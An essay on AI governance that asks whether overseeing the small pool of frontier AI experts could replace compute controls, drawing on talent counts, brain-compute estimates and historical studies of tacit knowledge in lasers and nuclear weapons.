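# Oversight of scarce AI experts as a substitute for control of computing power

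## Compute chokepoints and the case for overseeing people instead

Compute governance means controlling computing power to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Training a leading AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and "compute" refers to both the hardware and the operations. Governments already regulate compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and some American laws single out AI models based on the number of operations used to train them. Compute governance treats chips as a chokepoint, meaning an input that a project cannot do without and that a few actors can see, measure and withhold.

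Control of computing power is vulnerable to gains in efficiency. Somebody might find a way to use only a few dozen chips to build general AI, meaning a system that can learn and do most of the intellectual work people can do. Officials watching large data centres would not detect such a project. A government that still wanted to slow or supervise this work would need to control some other scarce input, and one candidate is the people who know how to build these systems.

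### What makes chips easy to regulate

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) identifies four properties that make chips appealing as a point of control: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and a concentrated supply chain. Large clusters are hard to hide. Twenty thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the building that houses them needs permits and a power allocation. An owner could put the building underground, and spotting it from the air does not reveal what the machines inside are computing, but it is still a physical site that can be found.

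Chips are excludable because they are physical. Whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and nobody else can use its capacity while it is in use. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because a published paper or a leaked file can be copied with almost no effort. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips can also be counted and their speeds are known, so an inspector can estimate what a cluster could train. Few firms can make chips, and a single manufacturer produces most of the world's most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines from a tiny number of suppliers.

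These properties let regulators set a numerical threshold. A 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required American companies to notify the government of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. When the order was issued, no publicly known model had reached that threshold. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second but in practice delivers perhaps 40% of that, so 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 H100s a hundred days.

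### How falling compute needs undo the rule

Researchers keep finding better training methods, and each one lowers the compute needed for a given level of ability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute study of how governments could lose the option of restraint, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²³, which about 29 H100s could perform in a hundred days, after a little over six years at the low rate or twenty months at the high one.

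Barnett argues that regulators must then keep lowering the threshold, and that the necessary cluster eventually becomes small enough to sit outside any monitored data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly notes that inspectors must monitor a large stock of chips from the start or keep expanding it. In Barnett's limiting case, a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model, and compute governance would probably be infeasible. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways to get around training thresholds: distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), letting a finished model compute for longer on each question, and fine-tuning, which typically takes under 1% of the original training compute.

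Some of this erosion has already happened. In December 2026 Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, published training figures for the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 notes in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without crossing that threshold in any single run, even with no limit on the pace of its internal research. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ instead, as IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*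 (2026).

The pseudonymous LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the disclosure was really bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute, and noted that the figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" does not rule out the strongest models having used more. Nesov guessed that if one of those took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations.

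That reading seems fair. Even a tenth of 10²⁶ operations would take nearly 3,000 H100s a hundred days, which a state could conceal but a small group probably could not. The disclosure is good evidence that legislators set the threshold too high, but much weaker evidence that general AI will need only as much hardware as fits in an office.

### Byrnes's estimate from the brain

The argument that human-level AI could run on modest computing power comes from neuroscience. In 2023 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AI, estimated that 10¹⁴ operations a second would be more than enough to run such a system. By "human-level" he meant able to invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a retail gaming card of the time, performs about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second.

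Byrnes starts from an earlier survey by Joe Carlsmith. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, for a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals a second. Byrnes lowers the top of that range to 10¹⁴. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations per signal. Byrnes uses 1, because one plausible account of what these synapses do comes down to simple AND and OR logic, and so arrives at 10¹⁴ operations a second.

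Byrnes regards this as a generous upper limit, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning method would write it directly for the chip instead of simulating neurons one by one. He compares this to emulating old video games. In 2011, a programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to reproduce a 3-megahertz Super Nintendo exactly, but in the 1990s less exact emulators ran the same games perfectly well at 25 megahertz. Byrnes puts the equivalent saving for brains at perhaps a hundredfold, though he says he has not derived this number. He also thinks memory would not be an obstacle, because an adult brain may store only about 10 gigabytes of usable information, which the card could read through a hundred times a second.

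The main objection is that brain operations do not translate directly into operations on graphics chips. Those chips reach their rated speed only when multiplying dense grids of numbers, while the brain's wiring is sparse, so a dense imitation would mostly process zeroes. One critic puts the true requirement at 10¹⁷ operations a second and adds that the card would stall while waiting for data from memory. An engineer who works on AI chips counted 68 terabytes of connection strengths in a brain, which would require about 960 data-centre cards and perhaps $50 million. Byrnes answers that these estimates are for copying the brain's circuitry, when only its method is needed. His answer is reasonable, but nobody has the method yet, so nobody can measure how fast it would run.

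Another objection is that slow chemical processes that hardly affect a passing thought may still matter a good deal to how a brain learns. For this reason, the researcher known as Davidad would allow about 1,000 operations per synapse per second, which also leads to 10¹⁷. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was 3 × 10¹⁷, though for a less demanding definition of human-level AI.

The dispute spans a factor of a thousand or more. It matters less for policy than its size suggests, at least for running a system, because about 250 H100s can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second and many companies own that many.

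### Discovery, training and running

Byrnes's figure is for the compute needed to run a finished system. Building that system also takes compute to discover the algorithm and train with it, and either amount could be large even if running the system takes little.

Today's AI models can take far more computing power to train than to run. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The gap looks much smaller for brains, since raising an engineer to age 20 takes roughly 20 times the computation of one year of that engineer's work. Holden Karnofsky, extrapolating from language models, suggested that the corresponding ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes says he is confused about which to believe.

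Estimates of training compute depend heavily on the assumptions used. Twenty years at Byrnes's 10¹⁴ operations a second comes to 6 × 10²² operations. Eighteen H100s could perform these in a hundred days, provided that the learning can run about seventy times faster than a human life. Davidad's 10¹⁷ operations a second gives 6 × 10²⁵, which would take 18,000 H100s over the same period. Karnofsky's ratio, applied to Byrnes's estimate of running compute, gives roughly 10³⁰, ten thousand times the legal threshold. Someone could therefore accept Byrnes's estimate and still expect chip controls on training to work for many years.

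Discovery is the hardest of the three to estimate, since it includes every experiment that failed. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is expensive. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Much of any such budget goes to serving customers. But Kaplan, who reports modest training runs, still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) all use it.

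Small experiments may also mislead, because many improvements are scale-dependent. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a design might save 10% in a run of 10²⁰ operations but make a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A team limited to small clusters could test such a design and discard it because the gain looked small.

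However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow algorithmic progress. Byrnes adds that far more people experiment on small clusters than on giant ones, so a method that needs little compute might well come from a start-up or a university group. Both sides could be right, since improving today's language models seems to benefit from large experiments, while finding an unknown method closer to the brain's might not. If discovery does need a lot of compute, chip controls would delay the first success even if they had no effect on the second.

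Experts matter for discovering new methods and training models, but much less for running a finished model. The largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and a person can copy them without understanding how they were made. Oversight of experts therefore has to take effect before a dangerous model exists, or at the latest before it leaks.

### Chips and experts, property by property

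| Property | Advanced chips | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Large clusters show in power demand, permits and aerial images | Skill has no outward sign; papers and job titles give partial clues |
| Countability | Inspectors can count units and add up their speeds | No agreed unit exists |
| Excludability | The holder can disconnect a user | A state can bar someone from a laboratory but cannot take back what that person knows |
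| Concentration | A few firms dominate each step of production | Depends on the task, and employers compete for the same people |
| Copying | More chips require a factory | An expert can teach, and so can the pupils |
| Rights | None | Privacy, association, thought and movement |

Sastry and colleagues compare people with computing power as targets of control and find people the worse target. Citation counts and similar measures of talent vary from field to field and favour older researchers. Sastry and colleagues also argue that civil liberties rightly limit what a government may do about talent, and that the accepted exceptions are mild, such as funding education or granting and refusing visas.

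Counting AI experts is harder than it may seem. A chip has a specification sheet, but the talent pool is the set of people able to do a stated task in building frontier or general AI, so its size depends on the task. Inventing a new training method, repeating a published one and keeping ten thousand chips running without faults require different skills. Anyone who claims that only a few hundred people can build general AI needs to specify which of these tasks they mean.

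Experts also differ from chips in that they can train others. An expert working for one laboratory is unavailable to a rival during that time, as a chip would be. But a visiting researcher may leave behind a trained team, whereas lending a chip does not create more chips.

People can also refuse to cooperate. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, after its employees protested. This independence can help a regulator when researchers turn down dangerous work, but it also lets them reject a government's terms and leave.

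### The argument in six premises

Anyone who proposes expert oversight as a substitute for chip control needs something like the following to be true.

1. *Modest compute suffices.* Someone can build general AI with too little compute for governments to notice. If this is false, chip controls go on working and there is less call for a substitute.
2. *Scarcity.* Few people can do it. Barnett describes the population able to advance the frontier as relatively small at present, and thinks a state would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed.
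3. *Identifiability.* Authorities can tell who these people are before they build anything.
4. *Persistence.* The skill stays scarce after somebody publishes the method. Papers and code carry explicit knowledge, the part that people can write down; the premise depends on how much remains as tacit knowledge, which passes mainly through practice and personal contact.
5. *No substitute.* Nothing else supplies the skill. The obvious rival is AI itself, and Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective once AI systems can automate the research.
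6. *Containment.* Controls hold people in place and do not cause displacement, the movement of experts to other countries, employers or secret work. Tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, one method Barnett discusses, fails if they relocate to a state that will not cooperate.

The first premise makes the next two harder to satisfy. When training is expensive, experts concentrate at the few companies that can pay for the chips, and a government can start identifying them from the payrolls. They no longer have that reason to concentrate if training becomes cheap. If the decisive idea needs only a university cluster, the person who has it may never have worked at a frontier laboratory, and no official would have thought to look for them. Expert oversight may therefore be most needed when experts are unusually hard to find.

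The argument is easier to defend if a government wants only a delay of a few years. It then needs persistence and containment to hold only that long, and it can tolerate some leakage. Chip controls could limit discovery in the meantime if discovery turns out to require a lot of computing power. A permanent ban needs every premise to hold indefinitely, even against people with strong reasons to try to get around it.

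### The instruments

Governments have used most of the available tools for overseeing experts in other fields. Nearly all of these tools depend on officials already knowing whom to watch. They differ mainly in whether they control people through secrecy, compulsion or money.

- Clearances grant access to secret information after an official investigation, as in nuclear weapons work.
- Vetting is the investigation of a person before and during access to sensitive work, and it can extend to private AI laboratories.
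- Registration obliges people to enter their names with an authority because of their skills or their work.
- Export rules on expertise require a licence to pass controlled know-how to foreigners, including a "deemed export" to a foreign person inside the country.
- Exit controls let a state stop people from leaving because of what they know.
- Redirection programmes pay experts in a dangerous field to do other work.
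- Retention pay keeps experts in approved institutions, the laboratories or companies in which a government permits and oversees the sensitive work.

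## How many people can build frontier AI, and where they work

Published estimates of how many people can build frontier AI range from a few dozen to hundreds of thousands. Most of the variation arises because the estimators considered different tasks: publishing at a leading conference, working on the technical staff of a leading laboratory, running a large training project or inventing a new learning algorithm. The choice of task can also reverse national rankings. *Identification and Development of AI Talent in the United States* (Myers, 2026) cites several forecasters who place the United States behind India and China in AI talent, whereas the country ranks first in counts of where elite researchers work.

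### Four ways to count

Conference papers are the easiest source to count. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), from the think tank MacroPolo, uses papers from NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences, and treats their authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in December 2022, about a quarter of those submitted. At four authors a paper, which is a guess, that is more than 10,000 people, or somewhat fewer if repeat authors are counted only once. Many of them have probably never worked on a frontier model. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, traced 87 authors from the 2019 conference to American institutions six years later and found that 40 were professors and 41 worked at companies. Counting papers also misses anyone whose employer keeps the work secret.

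The leading laboratories may have around 10,000 technical staff in total, though the evidence is poor. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put Anthropic at roughly 5,000 employees in June 2026, including lawyers and salespeople. The estimate assumes that five other laboratories are about as large and that a third of employees at all six do technical work.

Author lists give firmer and much smaller numbers for the people who worked on a single system. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, counted 265 authors on the document OpenAI released with its o1 reasoning model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models unsettled American markets in January 2025, credited 197 people on its V3 model, 148 of them as research and engineering staff. Most of the rest labelled data or handled business and compliance.

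The estimate of "a few hundred people" counts only those who know how to make a state-of-the-art model from start to finish. *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* (Mealha, 2026) gives roughly that number for people able to build frontier systems at scale, but doesn't explain where it comes from. In a 2025 Reuters report carried by the Gulf Times, eight people gave figures between a few dozen and around a thousand. *Researchers United?*, written by a venture capitalist and published by Brookings, quotes one unnamed technologist's estimate of "maybe 100" and adds that the number had since grown.

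These are all guesses by insiders, but a crude count gives a similar figure. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to its R1 reasoning model, and 31 people are authors on every one of its main papers. Ten laboratories with cores of that size would have between 180 and 310 such people. The premise that experts are scarce seems sound for building frontier AI, at least for now.

Estimates differ most on how many people can invent a new learning algorithm. In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the industry's hiring as a bet that a "medium-sized handful" of people will find the remaining ideas needed for superintelligence. Ma (2025), in *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet*, reports that Altman then put the number of people capable of such work far higher, probably in the tens or hundreds of thousands worldwide. Altman had a reason to give a high number, since Meta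 was trying to hire away his staff with enormous offers. Still, nobody has a better figure, because people who can invent an algorithm can be recognised only after they have done it.

### Companies and cities

People who have run large training projects work for only a few employers. Mealha lists OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence among the companies competing for them. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) likens frontier AI to a single connected ecosystem because top researchers keep moving between laboratories. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, Microsoft hired more than 20 researchers and engineers from Google, and xAI hired over a dozen from Meta. The staff lists of perhaps ten companies, including Chinese ones, would probably contain the names of most people with this experience.

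In the United States, these employers are also close together. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* notes that most frontier laboratories have their headquarters in California, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives a San Francisco address. A single inspectorate in northern California could therefore reach a good part of the American pool of experts. Foreign branches can be small. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, according to its accounts (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

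Former employees would be harder to track. In 2024, The Economist's *The AI brain drain affecting big tech such as Meta* reported, using a database of job moves, that one in seven AI workers leaving the five largest technology companies went to "stealth" start-ups, which had announced neither products nor plans.

### Countries of work and education

MacroPolo's dataset is the best available record of where elite researchers study and work. It defines each person's country of origin as the country where they earned their undergraduate degree. MacroPolo sampled 675 NeurIPS authors for the 2019 edition and repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference.

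| NeurIPS authors sampled | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Work in China | 11% | 28% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Work outside their country of origin | 55% | 42% |

The United States and China together employed 70% of the sample in both years, but the American share fell. An American register of every author working in the country would have covered nearly three-fifths of the sample in 2019 and about two-fifths in 2022. The share of researchers who come from China may be higher than the table suggests because, as a separate Brookings article points out, a Chinese student who takes a first degree at Berkeley counts as American. MacroPolo still found the United States far ahead as a place to work for roughly the top 2% of researchers.

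Some later accounts of the Tracker give figures that do not match the original. A website titled *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labelled version 3.0, gives three figures for 2024: 38% of top researchers took their first degrees in China, 72% of China-educated researchers work in the United States and 11% remain in China. Just Security repeats the first two as MacroPolo's findings. In the original data, 38% is the China-educated share of researchers at American institutions in 2022, as VnExpress's *How Chinese graduates fuel US dominance in AI* correctly reports. The 11% matches the share of all researchers who worked in China in 2019.

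The 72% figure is also hard to believe. The original figures imply that about a third of China-educated researchers worked in the United States in 2022 (38% of 42%, divided by 47%), so the share would have to have doubled in two years. The website also lists 9,087 accepted papers at three conferences but only 4,622 authors, although papers in this field usually have several authors. The 2022 edition is safer to cite.

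Another much-repeated finding is that 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign-born or foreign-educated. It comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and describes only 217 people. CSET used publications from 2010 to 2021 to rank researchers in the United States by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, which combines the two. It then merged the top hundred from each list. Fifty of the 217 came from China and 14 from India. Ten elite universities and companies accounted for 62% of the group.

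However, about 74% of the 217 held university posts while publishing their work, and most were late in their careers or retired. The finding is therefore stronger evidence about eminent professors than about the engineers who train today's models. The general pattern probably holds for these younger engineers too, since international students earn more than half of American master's degrees in AI-related subjects, according to Myers. A rule that admitted only citizens to sensitive work would exclude a large part of the workforce.

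CSET's method also shows how hard it would be to identify builders from public records. Half of the o1 authors had 338 citations or fewer when Zegart and Johnston looked them up, and their median h-index was 6, meaning six papers with at least six citations each. A regulator who built a register from citation rankings would list many retired professors and miss most of the team behind o1, one of the leading systems of its day. Payrolls would identify builders much better, but a government can demand them only from companies under its jurisdiction.

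### Who built DeepSeek's models

Most of DeepSeek's researchers have never studied or worked where the American government could oversee them. Zegart and Johnston used OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, to trace where the 223 researchers named on the company's first five papers had studied and worked. They found affiliations for 201. Of these, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had held an American affiliation, 31 of them for just one year. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes accounted for 53 researchers, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua University for 16.

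In June 2026 the same two researchers published an update for the Hoover Institution, covering seven papers and 356 authors, and little had changed. Among the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Eighty had some American affiliation, and most of them were now in China.

The core team, the 31 people who appear on all seven papers, were more likely to have worked abroad, and only ten of them had never held a post outside China. Foreign training may have mattered more to the company than the overall percentage suggests, though those ten show that it was not essential even for the core team.

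Some of the affiliation data look wrong. The American institutions in the first study include Boston Children's Hospital, a fuel-cell company and ORCID, which issues identity numbers to researchers. Language-model engineers are unlikely to have worked at these places, so the catalogue probably merged different people who share a name. Such mergers would add false foreign jobs to people's records, so the true share who never worked abroad could be higher than 53.5%. The catalogue can also undercount time abroad, because it misses people who studied in another country but published nothing there. The author lists also include data labellers and business staff, so the percentages describe the company more than its training team.

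Despite these faults, the study undermines any plan that one country could carry out alone. Chinese institutions can staff a near-frontier laboratory mostly with people who have never left China, and an American agency would have had no occasion to vet them.

### How a few hundred becomes thousands

A count of experts also goes out of date quickly, because laboratories grow and people leave them and teach others. A simple model gives a sense of the speed. It assumes that ten laboratories each have a core training team of 31, DeepSeek's figure, or 310 people in all. Each year a tenth of them leave the ten laboratories altogether, and the laboratories train replacements. Starting the year after they leave, each leaver trains one newcomer a year somewhere else. For simplicity, the model assumes that the newcomers train nobody.

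| | Start | After five years, teams stay the same size | After five years, teams grow 30% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core staff at the ten laboratories | 310 | 310 | 1,150 |
| People who have left | 0 | 155 | 280 |
| People whom the leavers have trained | 0 | 310 | 420 |
| Total | 310 | 775 | 1,850 |

If the count starts with the 148 research and engineering staff on V3 instead of the core 31, the same rules raise the estimate from about 1,500 people to 3,700 or 8,800.

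The rates are assumptions, but events so far suggest that they are cautious. The Economist reports that about half of the hundred-odd AI experts OpenAI had hired since 2016 had left by mid-2024, though some went to rival laboratories and would not count as leavers here. Pasricha reports in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic grew from 85 staff to 300 during 2023, and Mentat reports that it had roughly 5,000 by mid-2026. Core teams surely grow more slowly than whole companies, but DeepSeek's pool of authors still grew by 60% in a year.

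One person's departure can also matter far more than it does in the model. The eight researchers who wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models all left Google, and seven founded companies. Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, returned to China in 2023 and founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang's group consists of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, and he is one of only ten who had moved to Chinese institutions by 2025.

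The weakest assumption is the rate of teaching, which depends on how much of the skill is tacit. Even if each person who left needed five years to train one newcomer, the growing case would still reach about 1,500, because most of the increase comes from the laboratories' own hiring. A government could in principle limit that hiring, much as it can limit chips, but the companies would oppose it.

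Skills go stale, and someone who left in 2024 knows only the methods of 2024. The number of people who are fully up to date and able to compete at the frontier may therefore remain small for years. This is less reassuring for a regulator who worries about one fixed level of ability, because the number of people who know how to reach a given level mostly goes up.

### The inventor on no list

All these counts are based on people who do the kind of work today's laboratories do. The brain-like method Byrnes has in mind might come from a neuroscientist who has never trained a large model, or from a student with a few borrowed graphics cards. A register built from today's laboratories could list everyone in the table above and still omit the person who develops that method.

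Some of the people exploring such ideas do have a record. In August 2026 Scott Gray, a ten-year veteran of OpenAI who specialised in programming graphics chips, changed his online profile to say he was independent and exploring neuroscience-inspired AI, as 新智元's *万亿IPO前大震荡！OpenAI三天走俩高管，十年元老改简介走人* (2026) reported. A register would have to include former staff to cover someone in that position. To cover complete outsiders, officials would have to register everyone who might have the idea. On Altman's guess that could be hundreds of thousands of people, nearly all of whom will never invent anything of the kind, and officials would still have to guess which fields to include.

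The usual reply is that turning an idea into a working system takes a lot of work by people with a track record. DeepSeek's V3 is decent evidence for this. The company credited 148 researchers and engineers, even though training took only 2.788 million chip-hours (about 1,160 chips running for a hundred days), far below the 10²⁶ threshold. According to Brookings, such staff run clusters of unprecedented size and know in detail how the chips behave. An outsider with a promising method would probably have to recruit some of these people or take the idea to a laboratory that employs them. Officials who already watched the experienced engineers would then have a chance to notice.

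But much of this work exists because the clusters are large. A method that needed only thirty chips would not require engineers who can keep a thousand running together. The inventor would still have to get an unfamiliar algorithm to learn something useful, but may have more experience with that problem than anyone else. So the reply seems fairly strong for a method that needs a thousand chips, but much weaker for one that needs thirty.

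## Tacit knowledge: what publication leaves out

Once a method is public, overseeing experts is useful only if other people cannot learn it by reading about it. Sociologists and historians who studied lasers, nuclear weapons and laboratory biology found that newcomers who had the documents usually still needed long practice, or help from someone who had already succeeded. But most of the states known to have tried hard to build nuclear weapons managed it in about ten years or less, so the evidence points to a delay rather than a permanent barrier.

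### What counts as tacit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain, summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can ride a bicycle, for example, but hardly anyone could write instructions that would teach a child to do it. Dennis explains in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that Polanyi also had a political purpose. He thought that Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union had endangered the freedom of science, and some British scientists wanted the state to plan research too. Polanyi answered that research depends on personal skill that no state can possess, so scientists should run it themselves. People who favour overseeing experts agree that the skill belongs to individual scientists, but conclude that the state should watch them.

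A 1995 article by MacKenzie and his fellow sociologist Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), defines tacit knowledge more exactly, as knowledge that nobody has put completely into words and perhaps nobody could. Documents and computer files therefore cannot pass all of it on. A regulator needs to know whether the knowledge is impossible to write down or just unwritten so far, because someone could still publish the unwritten kind.

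Harry Collins, another sociologist, separates these possibilities in a 2010 book. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could write down but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realise others lack it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and a person picks it up by taking part. Taber (2013), reviewing the book, notes that some craft knowledge spreads between laboratories only when staff move, and that Collins counts part of it as collective. If Collins is right, an expert who leaves a team takes away only part of what the team could do.

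It helps policymakers to distinguish skill that takes practice from secrets, missing equipment and omitted details. Secrets can leak and missing equipment can be bought, while omitted details are easier to mistake for skill. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes how Iranian engineers lost many uranium centrifuges before they found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat that unbalanced the machines. Carrigan offers this as an example of tacit knowledge, but one line in a manual would have prevented the losses, and the engineers worked out the cause themselves, which probably took weeks. Someone who lacks skill that takes practice could still fail with the leaked file, a full manual and the right machine.

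### The laser that nobody built from papers alone

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new gas laser, the TEA laser, which it had operated in secret for two years. The equipment needed to copy it cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, 1974). He interviewed their staff and later visited the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

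Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried, using sources that included unpublished internal reports. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. The British government's defence laboratory, which Collins calls Grimbledon, became the main source for other British laboratories. A Scottish university learned from Americans to whom it was already connected through a shared doctoral supervisor.

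Collins mapped twelve transfers of information between laboratories. Four involved a fellowship, a student placement or some other long stay. In eleven, the people already had some connection, and the other began with a letter from a stranger. Every laboratory that taught another had a working laser. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser.

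Some of what the papers left out was secret. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains enough to show that the work was done, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Competing universities answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask learned little.

Other gaps arose because nobody knew which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins recalls that a builder working from a circuit diagram would naturally put a large, heavy capacitor on the bench. That made the wire to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

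Contact with a source laboratory could also mislead. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory filed the electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

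This is good evidence that contact helped, but it does not show how long a laboratory would have needed without any. Help was usually available by telephone, so few people had much reason to keep working from the papers alone. Collins warns that the case probably suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and experimental. He also mentions that Grimbledon and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. A strong team already working on the same problem may therefore lose little by having no teacher.

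Repeating a result can take much longer. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) examined Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating. Western laboratories failed for about twenty years to repeat them, and succeeded only after a group from Glasgow had visited Moscow and a Moscow scientist had visited Glasgow.

### Whether the world could forget how to make nuclear weapons

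MacKenzie and Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons. They argued that if nobody designed or made such weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, some of the necessary skill would die out. Documents would survive, but people starting a new programme would have to reinvent part of what their predecessors knew. They called this "uninvention".

The physics on paper was not enough to build the first atomic bombs. The Independent recounts that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them, because the work would be too easy. Within three years the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

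MacKenzie and Spinardi also argue that weapons designers rely on judgement learned in practice. They interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of American weapons laboratories, who told them that even the best computer models left out important physics. New designers learned from senior ones which results to trust, and took about five years to become useful and ten to train fully. One designer had tried to put everything into a secret textbook and given up. An interviewee counted only about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976. That count leaves out thousands of other people whose work the designers needed, and the estimates that a few hundred people can build frontier AI leave out supporting workers in a similar way.

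Some interviewees had a motive to stress their own judgement because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, which would end the practice they valued. But MacKenzie and Spinardi found that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons, and simple weapons tolerate more error.

The remaining premise is that later programmes had to repeat much of the earlier work, even when they had detailed information about it.

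| Programme | Start | First test | What it had from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy, but no experienced people |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Former members of the British team at Los Alamos, and a manual compiled from memory |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | Some experience of producing nuclear materials, but no known design |
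| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and some data, but no experienced designers |

None of the later programmes was faster than the American one, but the dates are weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Each programme also had to produce its own nuclear material, and MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. The British had experienced people, yet they took a year longer than the Soviets, who had only documents. Stalin gave his programme very high priority, while British officials struggled to get skilled staff released from other departments. Money and political support may explain more of the differences in speed than personal contact does.

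The amount of repeated work is more persuasive evidence. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, asked for seventy people but needed many times that number. He later said that the spy's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work. Britain first planned an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952, its programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

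Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, is a less convincing case. Its first two tests failed even though it had access to the files at Los Alamos, and Dennis treats this as an excellent example of missing skill. But its designers were trying something new, so the failures are weak evidence of how hard it was to copy an existing weapon. Other countries' first tests all seem to have worked.

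MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge several limits to uninvention. People would still know that nuclear weapons are possible, which makes failure less discouraging and investment easier to justify. Civilian nuclear engineers would keep related skills alive. A crude weapon might also need less skill than any state programme has used. The step from atomic to hydrogen bombs seems to have depended less on tacit knowledge, since three of the four countries known to have followed the United States took that step faster than it did.

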